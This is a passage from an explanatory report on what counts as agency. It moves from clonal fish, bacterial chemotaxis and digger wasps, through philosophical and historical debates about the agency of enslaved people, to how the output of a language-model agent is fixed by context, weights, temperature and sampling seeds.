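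This weakens the fish as evidence of independence from surroundings, because before birth a fish's surroundings are its mother. The experiments rule out the idea that a molly's behaviour is fixed by its genes and the conditions the researchers controlled after birth, but they can't rule out that it is fixed by a longer history. Bierbach and colleagues also mention tiny differences in temperature, scent or food, whose effects might grow if, for example, a slightly more active fish finds more to eat and so becomes more active still. Chance events in the growing embryo are another possible explanation, in which case the surroundings don't fix the differences between fish, but the fish don't control them either.

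Differences between individuals are also less relevant to the bare definition than they seem. A fish that is always faster than its sister may have a different make-up. The bottom row of the table is more relevant because it shows the same fish behaving differently at different times in nearly the same conditions. Some of that variation will be measurement error or unnoticed changes in the tank, but much of it probably comes from the fish's passing states, which are what the definition is about. In this respect the tethered flies are better evidence than the clones.

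*Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, a 2023 paper, lists similar findings in fruit flies, mice and aphids, so the molly is not an isolated case.

### How a bacterium finds food

A fly has a brain that might contain an initiator, but *Escherichia coli* is a single cell, and biologists know in great detail how it moves. It has several flagella, each with a rotary motor. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the cell swims in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When they turn clockwise, it tumbles on the spot and ends up facing a more or less random direction. According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, a run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

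The cell cannot steer towards food. As Armitage (2024), in *Twists and turns*, explains, bacteria are generally too small to detect that a chemical is stronger at one end of the body than at the other, so they have to compare the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. If things are getting better, the cell puts off its next tumble. Runs in good directions therefore last longer than runs in bad ones, and over time the cell drifts towards the food. This movement in response to chemicals is called chemotaxis, and it works as follows:

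1. An attractant binds to the outer part of a receptor in the cell membrane and changes the receptor's shape.
2. The change makes an enzyme on the inside, CheA, less active.
3. CheA normally adds phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then binds to the motors and triggers tumbles. With CheA less active, there is less phosphate on CheY, and the run continues.
4. Over the next few seconds, an enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity. Another enzyme, CheB, removes methyl groups when CheA is too active.

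The methyl groups serve as a memory because they lag behind. Let C be the concentration now, on some convenient scale, and M the concentration to which the methyl groups have adjusted the cell. As a rough simplification, the tendency to tumble depends on the difference:

D = M − C

Suppose two cells are side by side at a concentration of 5. One has just come from a concentration of 4, so its D is −1 and it keeps going. The other has come from 6, so its D is +1 and it soon tumbles. Their present surroundings are the same, but they behave differently because their internal states differ.

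That difference disappears if E includes every concentration the cells have met, because we can then work out M, just as we could work out the toggle's state by counting heads. But chance also plays a part in chemotaxis, so a bacterium's surroundings do not fix its behaviour, however long the record. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes how, without a gradient, an intermediate amount of phosphate on CheY produces a random sequence of runs and tumbles.

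A cell's tendency to tumble also changes over time. In an experiment described in the review *Non-Genetic Diversity in Chemosensing and Chemotactic Behavior*, researchers kept cells in a liquid without any chemical signal and watched beads attached to their flagella. Each cell's tendency to tumble rose and fell over tens of seconds. The fluctuations stopped when the researchers blocked the methyl system, so the chemistry that gives the cell its memory also causes the fluctuations. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* (Keegstra, Kamino and colleagues, 2017) reports that signalling varied both between genetically identical bacteria and within a single bacterium over time. It traces the variation within a cell to at least two sources, one of which remained when the methyl system was missing.

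It is hard to be sure that such changes start inside the cell. *Spontaneous switching in a protein signalling array reveals near-critical cooperativity*, a paper from January 2026, points out that in earlier work on mutants whose signalling flipped between fully on and fully off, an attractant was present the whole time. Stray changes in its concentration might have caused the flips. The bead experiment avoids this problem because there was no attractant.

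### Whether the bacterium's goals are its own

*E. coli* therefore meets the bare definition, but so did the radioactive atom. Whether it also meets the strengthened definition depends partly on how its swimming relates to the rest of its life, which biologists have disagreed about.

In 1969 Julius Adler argued that chemotaxis in *E. coli* depends on which chemicals touch the cell's receptors, not on whether the cell can use them. The bacteria swam towards some chemicals that they could not metabolise and ignored others that they metabolised readily. Some mutants could still feed on a chemical but no longer swam towards it. If Adler was right, a starving cell and a well-fed one should respond in the same way to a given concentration of a chemical.

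*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) collects the opposing evidence. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* is attracted only to what it can metabolise. If researchers block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops being attracted to that one but not to the others, and if it has another food source, it stops responding to attractants altogether. Later experiments found that *E. coli* does swim towards glycerol, one of the foods Adler thought it ignored, and that it must use oxygen to be attracted to it. *E. coli* also has a receptor, Aer, which mainly senses the energy level inside the cell, according to the 2026 review *Bacterial aerotaxis*.

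Egbert and colleagues also simulated a cell that has no receptors and tumbles more when its metabolism is going well. It stayed where there was food and wandered off where there was none. The simulation shows only that such a system could work. In *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (2013), Egbert found that simple versions of metabolism-based and metabolism-independent systems each fail in some situations on their own, and that a simple switch between them can overcome this. Real *E. coli* seems to have both systems.

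So the behaviour appears to originate in the system itself. Unlike a turnspit, the cell has a metabolism that maintains the flow of protons driving its motors, and the state of that metabolism affects when the motors reverse.

The case that bacteria have goals of their own is also fairly good. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, Andringa, Van Den Bosch and Wijermans (2015), in *Cognition from life*, derive a living thing's norms from its need to keep itself going. Adler's results, which seemed to separate swimming from feeding, support this case, because a cell that swims up a gradient of something it can't eat has failed at something. Its ancestors' success in finding food explains why it has the receptors at all. If its goal were just to reach the chemical, it would have succeeded, but that goal would not explain the receptors.

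The philosopher Tyler Burge draws the line for agency above bacteria. In "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), he describes a primitive kind of agency that requires no perception or thought. He defines it as behaviour of the whole organism that serves its needs and comes from a capacity to coordinate its parts. Walking and eating are things an animal does in a way that its heartbeat and digestion are not. Burge was inclined to count the swimming of a paramecium, a single cell much larger than a bacterium, which beats thousands of tiny hairs in a coordinated way.

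A bacterium's agency looks doubtful by this standard. Biologists distinguish taxis, in which an organism directs its movement with respect to a stimulus, from kinesis, in which the stimulus only changes how fast it moves or how often it turns. Despite its name, chemotaxis in *E. coli* is closer to kinesis, because no single run is aimed at the food and each new direction is random.

Still, this seems a better reason to place the bacterium low on the scale than to leave it off. A person who has lost her keys in the dark may also feel about at random and search longer where the ground seems promising. This counts as a search because she adjusts it to results, even if none of her movements is aimed at the keys. The bacterium's adjustments are far cruder, but they involve the whole cell and it would go hungry without them, so it just meets the strengthened definition.

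### The wasp that repeats herself

Philosophers' favourite example of a creature that is not really in charge of itself is an insect, a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which may seem odd if a bacterium can be an agent. The female paralyses a cricket, brings it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside to look around, apparently as a precaution. Then she comes out and drags it in for her young to eat. But if somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she puts it back at the entrance and goes in to look again. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never took the cricket straight in.

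Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" in 1982 for this kind of mindless routine. Two years later, Daniel Dennett used the wasp in *Elbow Room*, a book about free will, to express a common fear that we might be sphexish too, and that a clever enough observer would see it.

Fred Keijzer went back to the original reports in "The Sphex Story" (2013). The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre first described the repetition in 1879, after testing one wasp forty times. But when he repeated the test in another colony, the wasps gave up the inspection after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. Keijzer found that in later studies, the last from 1985, some wasps also repeated themselves for a long time and others did not. Cognitive scientists nevertheless kept telling a version that left out these exceptions, as if it showed how insects in general behave.

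Keijzer's criticism undermines the story as evidence about insects. But even if the story were true of every wasp, it would not show that a wasp's surroundings fix what she does. A wasp with no burrow to stock does not go through the routine when she comes across a cricket, so her response depends on her internal state, even if it never varies while she is in that state. Testing whether her surroundings fix her behaviour would require changing her internal state while keeping the surroundings the same, and moving the cricket forty times changes the surroundings instead.

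The repetition would not show that the goal isn't the wasp's own, either. Something may have got into the burrow since she last looked, and few wasps can have lost much by checking again before Fabre's experiments. Forty repetitions would show that she doesn't learn from this particular kind of interference. That limitation would put her below an animal that can set itself new targets on Farnsworth's scale of levels of control. But it is a limitation in how well she pursues her goal, which presupposes that she has one.

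### Cows, spiders and beings that reflect

Steward also counts some very simple-looking animals as agents, though for a different reason. She requires an agent to have some kind of point of view, in addition to the settling that led to her argument about determinism. A cow crossing a field can go round a puddle on either side, or stop to look at a dog. Steward thinks we can't make sense of such behaviour unless we treat the cow as a subject to whom things appear a certain way.

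Steward's conditions draw the line in a different place from the strengthened definition, since a bacterium has goals in the modest sense above but presumably no point of view. Insects fall somewhere in between. The tethered fly certainly produces its own turns, but the record of its turning force doesn't show whether the fly experiences anything. This makes Steward's line harder to apply in practice, because researchers can test whether a fly's surroundings fix its behaviour by keeping those surroundings constant, but nobody knows how to run a similar test for a point of view.

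Philosophers who tie action to intention would count far fewer organisms as agents. Donald Davidson argued in "Rational Animals" (1982) that only creatures with language have beliefs. He used Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up the oak. We naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether it also believes that the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, or in the same tree as last time, supposing the oak is both. There seems to be no answer. More fundamentally, he thought that having a belief requires understanding that beliefs can be wrong, and that this understanding requires language. If he was right, dogs have no intentions, and on his theory of action they do not act.

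Davidson's questions show that we should be careful about describing a dog's thoughts in our own sentences, but they don't show that the dog isn't looking for the cat. It would stop barking and run to the maple if the cat moved or mewed, and barking up the wrong tree is failure by the dog's own standard, however we describe its state of mind. That is enough to meet the strengthened definition. Davidson's requirement would also exclude a ten-month-old baby who crawls across a room to get a ball, and most people would reject the theory before they denied that the baby is an agent.

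Philosophers who emphasise reflection can still accept that animals act. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person, unlike an animal, can care about which of her desires moves her to act. But in "The Problem of Action" (1978) he used a spider to show how widespread action is. A spider guides its own legs when it walks, but not when a boy pulls them in the same pattern with strings. Frankfurt thought this was the same contrast as the one between a person's actions and the mere movements of her body. Christine Korsgaard, who puts reflection at the centre of human agency, also holds that other animals act. In her view, their instincts supply the principles they act on, while human beings have to choose theirs.

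## Enslaved people

A slaveholder could decide where another person slept, what work she did and whether she ever saw her children again. If orders and threats could ever fix everything a person did, we would expect to see it in slavery. But enslaved people were plainly agents, and we know that without a definition. If defining agency only as behaviour not fixed by surroundings implied that slavery made someone less than an agent, we should give up the definition.

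### Threats and chains

When sailors carry a captive in irons onto a ship, boarding is not something he does, just as Dretske's rat does not move its paw when the scientist moves it. If he walks up the gangplank because a sailor is holding a whip, he acts, even though he has no acceptable alternative.

A threat works by giving someone a reason to act. The captive has to understand what the sailor wants, believe that the sailor will use the whip, care about the pain and judge that walking is better than refusing. These are all facts about the captive, and if any of them were different, he might not walk. In his 2003 essay *On Agency*, the historian Walter Johnson points out that slaveholders' terror likewise depended on its victims' capacity to suffer, fear and desire.

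The same threat can therefore have different results. In the *Discourses*, Epictetus describes men who must hold a chamber pot for somebody else or be beaten and go without food. One thinks only of the beating and the food, and holds the pot. Another finds the task intolerable and refuses.

Coerced work can also meet the strengthened definition, which requires behaviour to serve the agent's own goals. A man who cuts cane to avoid a whipping serves his owner's goal of selling sugar, but he also serves his own goal of not being hurt, which he must already have for the threat to work.

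Threatening people is not always clearly different from physically moving them. Hunger, lack of sleep and long torture can wear down someone's ability to weigh reasons at all, and pain then works more like a shove than a threat. But most of the work slaveholders forced people to do required them to still be able to follow instructions and look ahead.

Coercion makes behaviour less varied, which is a problem for any measure of agency based on variety. Suppose an enslaved woman with a free Sunday is equally likely to work in her garden, visit her sister, mend clothes or sleep. Our uncertainty about what she will do is 2 bits. On Monday an overseer orders her to the fields and threatens to whip her. On such mornings she goes 99 times in 100 and hides once, so the uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. If agency were measured by variety, hers would fall by 96 per cent overnight and recover the following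 Sunday.

That can't be right, because she remembers, plans and judges as well on Monday as on Sunday. A free mother who would never leave her baby in a burning house also shows no variety in her behaviour, and nobody doubts that she acts. So the definition has to concern a person's capacity to behave differently in the same surroundings if her internal state were different. With the same overseer at the same gate, the enslaved woman might stay behind if she believed her child was dying. She has this capacity whether or not anybody lets her use it.

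Frederick Douglass's *Narrative* (1845) describes a case in which the internal state did change. In 1834, when Douglass was about sixteen, his owner hired him out to Edward Covey, a Maryland farmer with a reputation for breaking slaves. Covey whipped him almost every week for six months, and Douglass writes that this broke him in body and spirit. In August he fought back, for nearly two hours by his own account, although Covey's power over him was the same as in July. Covey never whipped him again. During the fight Covey called for help from Bill, another enslaved man hired out to him. Bill answered that his master had hired him out to work, not to help whip Douglass, and left the two men to fight.

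### Aristotle's living tool

The best-known argument that some people lack the relevant capacity is in Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle classes a slave as a living tool. A ship's pilot, for example, has a lifeless tool in the rudder and a living one in the look-out. If shuttles could weave by themselves, Aristotle says, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He adds that a slave belongs wholly to the master, as a part belongs to a whole.

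Aristotle thought that some people are slaves by nature. He believed that they lack reason themselves but can grasp it when someone else supplies it, while other animals only obey their instincts. He wrote that the slave "has no deliberative faculty at all", and by deliberation he meant working out what to do to reach some end.

Much of what Aristotle says about actual slaves is hard to reconcile with this. A look-out is useful because he notices things the pilot has missed and judges which are worth reporting. Aristotle says that owners who can afford it leave their households to stewards while they occupy themselves with philosophy or politics. The steward would presumably have been a slave, and he could hardly have run a household without deliberating about what to buy and whom to send for it. Aristotle also says that the master only needs to know how to order the work that the slave must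 know how to do.

Aristotle sees some of the difficulty himself. If slaves have virtues such as courage and justice, he asks, how do they differ from free people? But since they are human beings and share in reason, it seems absurd to say that they have none. He decides to credit them with as much virtue as their work requires. He then criticises people who say that masters should only give slaves orders, arguing that slaves need admonition even more than children do. Admonishing someone means giving him reasons, which would be pointless if he could not weigh them.

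A defender of Aristotle could say he meant that natural slaves lack only the ability to deliberate about how to live, and so might still plan a dinner. This reading makes the text more consistent, but it doesn't fit his later remark in the *Politics* that it is better to offer all slaves their freedom as a reward. Someone who could not think about how to live would have little reason to work for years towards a different life.

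Aristotle also had no reliable way of telling who the natural slaves were. He admits that nature intends to give slaves and free people different bodies but often fails, and that the soul is harder to see than the body. He also accepts that war and law enslave people who are not slaves by nature. So even if his argument had been sound, it would not have justified holding any particular person as a slave.

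Aristotle's natural slave would still be an agent under the bare definition, because following an order requires understanding it. His claim that the slave is a living but separate part of the master's body is a greater problem for the strengthened definition, since a part has no goals apart from those of the whole. But the slave is not part of the master, because a slave can go hungry while the master eats, feels beatings that the master does not feel and, unlike a hand, can run away.

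### Epictetus on what no master can compel

Epictetus was born into slavery in the first century and belonged to Epaphroditus, a freedman of the emperor Nero, before he gained his freedom and taught philosophy. He thought that our judgements and choices are always in our power, while our bodies, property and reputations never fully are. He tells an imagined tyrant, "You may fetter my leg, but my will not even Zeus himself can overpower."

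To the objection that the fear of death does compel people, Epictetus answers that they are compelled by their own opinion that obeying is better than dying. He calls this will compelling will. This account of how threats work is accurate, and it explains why coercion is not external determination. The threat comes from the surroundings, but its effect depends on how the person judges it.

But Epictetus goes further when he talks to a father who was so distressed by his small daughter's illness that he left the house until someone sent word that she was better. Epictetus tells him that the illness did not make him leave, since the child's mother and nurse loved her too and stayed. He concludes that only our own opinions and wills cause what we do, never death, exile or pain.

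This is a mistake, because an action can have causes in both the surroundings and the person. The father would have stayed at home if his daughter had been well. Epictetus has shown that her illness did not fix what the father did, which is all the bare definition requires. If he were right that the illness was no cause at all, it would be hard to see why a slaveholder who threatens someone bears any responsibility for what she then does.

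His view also requires a great deal of enslaved people. A long enough beating can make anyone unable to think about arithmetic, even if nobody can be forced to agree that two and two make five. The doctrine could also suit owners, since it defines freedom in a way that requires them to give up nothing. Epictetus did tell masters that their slaves were their kin and children of the same god. When an imagined master replies that he has bought them, Epictetus says that the master is looking to the "wretched laws of dead men" and not to the laws of the gods, but he does not go on to say that the master should free them.

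Epictetus also tells a story about Felicion, a shoemaker whom Epaphroditus sold as good for nothing. One of the emperor's men bought Felicion, who became the emperor's shoemaker. Epaphroditus was soon flattering him and consulting him on business, though Felicion was presumably no wiser than before.

### Traders without legal personality

Roman owners depended on the judgement of enslaved people in much more ordinary ways. They often let a slave run a shop, lend money or trade with a fund called a *peculium*. The fund legally belonged to the owner, because a slave could own nothing, but the slave managed it and might eventually buy his freedom with it. According to Legal History Blog's *Fleckner on Peculium* (2013), the fund gave its recipient some financial independence and let the owner take part in a business indirectly and at lower risk.

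The risk was lower because the owner's liability was usually limited to the value of the fund. If a slave with a *peculium* of 10,000 sesterces ran up debts of 15,000, the creditors could normally recover only 10,000 from the owner. They could recover more if the owner had ordered the deal, put the slave in charge of the business or kept some of the proceeds. Atanasov (2020) explains that both the *peculium* and this limit depended on a grant from the owner.

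In *Callistus's Case*, Zwalve discusses a dispute from 222. Callistus had made a contract with a slave and wanted to sue the owner, who replied that he owed no more than the *peculium*. Callistus asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could claim the rest, and on what ground. The dispute depends on the slave having made a real bargain, though the owner may not have known its terms.

*Early elements of the corporate form* argues that Roman businesses run by slaves had the main features of a modern corporation, including limited liability and the ability to continue when the people behind them changed. Roman law generally restricted one person's power to act legally for another, so a free employee could not simply bind his employer. A slave could act for his owner more directly because he was not a legal person. *Incomplete Organizations* disputes part of this account, arguing that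 the creditors of a slave-run business had no first claim on its assets, so the business was not truly separate from its owner.

Neither side disputes that the slave ran the business. He was a delegate with wide discretion, but he had no legal personality, could not sue and had never had the chance to refuse the role. This combination was not unusual in Rome, but it would be impossible under the American Restatement, which requires an agent to be a person and to consent.

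Owners also had the principal-agent problem. In *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-run Businesses*, Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci studied businesses run by slaves who belonged to several owners. The evidence suggests that most of these businesses were small or medium-sized. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci suspect that they were held back because owners had trouble governing the slave in charge and the business had trouble getting credit. Owners had trouble governing the slave because a slave, unlike a rudder, has purposes of their own.

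### Property that could commit crimes

American law treated enslaved people as property more thoroughly than Roman law had, but it could not treat them as property in every respect. *The Federalist* No. 54, a 1788 essay that historians usually attribute to James Madison, defends the constitutional rule that counted three-fifths of a state's slaves towards its seats in Congress. The essay's speaker, an imagined Southerner, says the law treats slaves partly as property and partly as persons. Their owners can sell them and punish them at will, as they can animals. But the law also protects slaves' lives against other people's violence, and it punishes slaves for their own violence, which it would not do to mere property.

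The law often gave enslaved people very little protection. John Mann had hired Lydia, an enslaved woman in North Carolina, for a year. When he tried to punish her for a small offence, she ran. He called on her to stop, she kept running, and he shot and wounded her. A jury convicted him of assault, but the Supreme Court of North Carolina overturned the verdict in *State v. Mann* (1829). Judge Thomas Ruffin wrote that a slave's work could be expected only from "one who has no will of his own", and that only uncontrolled authority over the body could produce such obedience.

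This description does not fit the facts of Lydia's case. She ran because she did not want Mann to punish her, and he fired because she disobeyed his order. Ruffin was describing what slaveholders wanted a slave to be, and he concluded that the law must let them use violence because real people were not like that.

Courts treated enslaved people as having a will when they were accused of crimes. In 1855 a Missouri court tried Celia, an enslaved woman of about nineteen who had killed her owner, Robert Newsom, after he had raped her for years. Her lawyers argued that a state law against forcing "any woman" gave her a right to resist. The judge refused to let the jury consider this argument, the jury convicted her of murder, and the state hanged her that December. The court thus treated Celia as enough of an agent to be guilty of murder while refusing to let her rely on a law that protected women.

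Saidiya Hartman discusses Celia's case in *Scenes of Subjection* (1997). She argues that the law recognised enslaved people's intentions and reason only when it held them criminally liable, so this recognition exposed them to punishment and gave them no protection. This is a good reason not to assume that being classed as an agent benefits someone, since the effect depends on what consequences the classifiers attach to it.

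### Historians and "agency"

Hartman's criticism also applied to historians. In 1959 Stanley Elkins argued that slavery controlled people so completely that it cut them off from their African past, until they saw themselves in their masters' degrading terms. Many historians of the next generation set out to refute him with evidence of families, religion, sabotage and revolt. They often described their task as giving the slaves back their agency.

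In *A Nettlesome Classic Turns Twenty-Five*, published in Commonplace, Johnson objected to the idea that historians can "give" enslaved people agency. Those people are dead, so a historian may be able to give them a better history but not agency. He also found it absurd, with a trace of racism left in it, that historians could win jobs and prizes for arguing that a group of human beings were human beings.

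In *On Agency*, Johnson argues that historians had treated three different things as one: being human, acting of one's own will, and resisting slavery. He criticises, for example, the claim that slaves who made their masters acknowledge their independent will were thereby resisting. Johnson replies that some enslaved people used their will to collaborate with slaveholders or to betray a planned escape, which was agency but not resistance. Enslaved people were also hungry, sad, funny and in love, and he does not want historians to treat all of this as either a symptom of slavery or resistance to it.

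He mentions in passing that "agency" has another meaning, in which a person is the instrument of someone else's purpose. This is close to what this report means by "delegate". In slavery, both meanings of "agency" apply at once. An enslaved driver put in charge of a gang of other slaves was the owner's instrument, but he had some choice in how hard he drove them.

Johnson also complains that the word "agency" is too abstract. Breaking a hoe and leading a revolt, as Nat Turner did in Virginia in 1831, are both agency, but they had different causes and consequences. The historian Eugene Genovese had claimed that small acts of defiance strengthened slavery, because they used up anger that might have gone into revolution. Johnson disagrees. He thinks that covering for a friend or feeding a runaway taught people whom they could trust, and that revolts depended on that trust. Someone who only labels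 all these acts "agency" is unlikely to ask how one led to another.

The essay changed the field, and U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2018) points out that it was also a change of direction for Johnson, whose *Soul by Soul*, published four years earlier, had emphasised individual acts of resistance. In a later essay, reposted on the website IBW21, he lists actions that historians reduce to the single moral that agency proved the slaves' humanity. The list includes singing a spiritual, starting a revolution and having a good idea about how to run a sluiceway.

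Hartman's doubts went deeper. Slave traders made people dance on the way to the auction, and owners encouraged singing and holidays because they thought contented workers were easier to manage. A historian who sees only self-expression in these performances misses their purpose. Christopher Freeburg takes Hartman to mean that slave culture contained no opposition and only reinforced the masters' power. This reading is probably too strong, since she also writes about people who slipped away at night to meetings their owners had forbidden. Freeburg thinks the term "agency" has helped scholars describe both the richness of slaves' resistance and the power they faced.

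Several historians have since replied to Johnson. Manisha Sinha, writing in *Boston Review*, agrees that it is condescending to suppose that historians assign agency to enslaved people, but she links the problem he identifies to the neglect of a long tradition of radical black scholarship on both resistance and oppression. Satia (2023), in *The Forgotten Dreams of History-from-Below*, argues that his criticisms fit the way historians were using "agency" by 2003 better than they fit the idea's origins. The historians who took up the idea after the Second World War drew on anticolonial thought and wanted to challenge the very picture of people as separate, self-directing individuals that Johnson says is hidden in the word.

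Winant (2024), in *Longing and Hope and Sadness and Anger*, sides with Johnson on this point, arguing that historical conditions shape people, who do not exist before they enter society. Eller (2024), in *Into the Hills*, extends the discussion to the Caribbean after emancipation. Repression continued there and the archives are thin, so a triumphant story about freed people taking charge of their lives would be as misleading as one in which they did nothing.

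The bare definition escapes part of Johnson's criticism because it has so little content. It doesn't equate agency with resistance, since an informer meets it as easily as a rebel, or with humanity, since a bacterium meets it too. It is also compatible with Winant's point, because it doesn't require anyone's wishes to be uncaused. But Johnson's complaint about abstraction applies to it fully. Nat Turner's surroundings did not fully determine what he did, but a historian learns nothing about him from that fact.

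### Agency, freedom and autonomy

Historians quarrelled over the word "agency" partly because it can sound like another name for freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives an example that separates the two in *Republicanism* (1997). He imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with her. She does what she likes, but Pettit says she is not free, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. She also has good reason to watch his moods and keep him friendly. Pettit calls her condition domination and defines freedom as its absence.

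This woman is as much an agent as her free neighbour, and a measure based on variety might give both the same score. Her situation is wrong because of what someone else is able to do to her, and neither the definition nor the measure can detect that.

Marina Oshana uses a contented slave to make a similar point about autonomy. The slave has thought about his life, wants no other and endorses the motives he acts on, which is enough for autonomy on some accounts, including one that grew out of Frankfurt's work. Oshana argues that he is still not autonomous, because other people have the authority to decide how he lives. Critics might reply that a monk also puts himself under someone else's authority, and few people would say he has lost control of his life. But a monk can usually leave the monastery, while the slave needs his owner's permission to go.

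Epictetus would probably have sided with the slave, since he thought that anyone who wants only what is in his own power is free. He regarded a consul who lies awake worrying about the emperor's favour as a slave. Isaiah Berlin gave the best answer in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), arguing that if people become free by ceasing to want what they can't have, a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want nothing he forbids.

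The contented slave remains an agent under the strengthened definition too, whoever is right about freedom and autonomy. He plans his work, gets tired, prefers some tasks to others and would get out of the way of a falling tree. A person can therefore be an agent with no freedom in Pettit's sense and no autonomy in Oshana's.

### Whether this leaves out the wrong of slavery

One might object that the definition leaves out what matters about agency, because enslaved people meet it as fully as anyone else. Slavery was a great wrong, yet under this definition a person counts as an agent both before and after capture.

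The definition doesn't explain why slavery is wrong, and it would be a worse definition if it were designed to. If agency were defined so that slavery destroyed it, then the more completely a slaveholder succeeded, the less of an agent there would be for him to wrong. The slave Ruffin described as having no will of her own would have the weakest complaint. Slaveholders made much the same argument when they claimed that the people they held were unfit for anything else.

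Agency does help explain one part of the wrong. A person can coerce or dominate only something that has purposes to override, and a leaf has none. When Mann shot Lydia, he injured her body, but he also meant to stop her from doing what she had decided to do. If she had not been an agent, he could only have injured her.

Other parts of the wrong of slavery don't depend on agency in this way. Owners sold newborn babies, who had not yet made any plans. They also caused pain and grief, which would have been bad even for someone who could feel but not act. A bacterium is an agent in this thin sense and has no claim against being enslaved, so this kind of agency can't be enough to give a person such a claim. A full account of why slavery was wrong would have to mention suffering, families and the equal standing of human beings, none of which is part of the definition.

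## What fixes the output of a language-model agent

By the 1990s programmers were writing software that could work unattended, and computer scientists disagreed about which programs to call "agents". *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) compared about ten definitions. In a popular one, from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995), an agent works without direct human intervention, has some control over its actions and internal state, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

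Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this definition because it runs once and stops, and what it prints doesn't normally affect what it reads next. The bare definition also excludes it, but because the hours and wage rates somebody enters fix everything it prints. Franklin and Graesser admitted that a thermostat meets their definition. An agent's "own agenda" can be one that a designer built in, so their definition requires less than the strengthened definition does.

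In their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) were more interested in independence from the designer. They call a system "autonomous to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". Suppose a clockmaker knew that a customer would fly to Australia on a certain date, and built in a mechanism to move the hands by the right number of hours that day. The clock would show the correct time, but the clockmaker would deserve the credit.

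This is almost the reverse of the bare definition. A system learns from its surroundings, so the more it learns, the more its behaviour depends on how they have affected it. Russell and Norvig even treat an agent's behaviour as depending only on what it has perceived so far, unless it randomises. If the record of the surroundings includes all those perceptions, it fixes what the agent does. The two ideas are compatible only if the record starts after some of the learning, so that what the system has already learned counts as part of its internal state.

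Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features one chooses to observe. At a given level, an agent must change state in response to a stimulus, be able to change state without one, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a chatbot meets the third condition depends on the level. If a user tells it to answer only in French, someone reading the conversation sees its rules for answering change, while someone watching the calculations sees the same fixed formula before and after.

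In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca objects that an octopus's tentacles also meet the three conditions, which suggests that parts of agents can meet them as well as whole agents. The paper argues against treating existing AI systems as agents comparable to organisms.

These definitions were written for very simple software. Franklin and Graesser's example, Sumpy, ran in a computer's file system, where it moved around, compressed files, made backups and went to sleep when the machine was busy. Its programmers had written each of those behaviours. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Agents That Matter* that people now use "agent" more narrowly, and that many researchers treat it as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it pursues complex goals without instructions on how to reach them, needs little supervision, uses tools, and has a language model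 determine what happens next. Nobody has written a rule for each situation a language-model agent encounters.

### One turn of the loop

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use the example of a customer-support agent that can look up accounts, check whether a refund is allowed, issue credit, or pass the case to a human. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken. The agent then goes through these steps:

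1. An ordinary program assembles the context, which is the text the model will receive. It contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far, a list of tools and any records the program has retrieved.
2. The model's weights, the numbers that training has set, turn this context into a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one, and there are usually tens or hundreds of thousands of them.
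3. The software converts the scores into probabilities, and a sampler picks one token.
4. The chosen token joins the context and the model scores the next one, until the output is complete.
5. The program reads the output. If it has the form of a tool call, such as a request for the customer's order history, the program runs the tool.
6. The result enters the context, and the next turn begins.

A single token can change the rest of the run. If the sampler picks a token that begins a request for the order history, the next context will contain that history, but if it picks one that hands the case to a human, the agent may never see it.

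Russell and Norvig gave a lookup table as an example of an agent with no autonomy, because its designer has filled in every answer beforehand. A language model's step from context to next-token scores could in principle also be written as a table, but nobody could fill it in. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of just twenty tokens. Training determines what the weights compute, and the developers discover much of it only by running the model.

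### Temperature

The sampler has a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly it favours high scores. If s is a token's score and T is the temperature, its probability is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose only three tokens have a realistic chance, and that they begin the words "lookup", "refund" and "escalate", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The last column of the table gives the entropy of the next token for someone who knows the context.

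| Temperature | "lookup" | "refund" | "escalate" | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. The context, weights and scores are the same in all three rows, which differ only in a number that a developer typed into a settings file.

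### Seeds and other people's requests

Even at a temperature of 1, the sampler usually uses a pseudorandom generator that starts from a seed, rather than a physical source of randomness such as radioactive decay. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the output is fixed if the generator's state, the weights, the context, the sampling procedure and the details of the arithmetic are all fixed.

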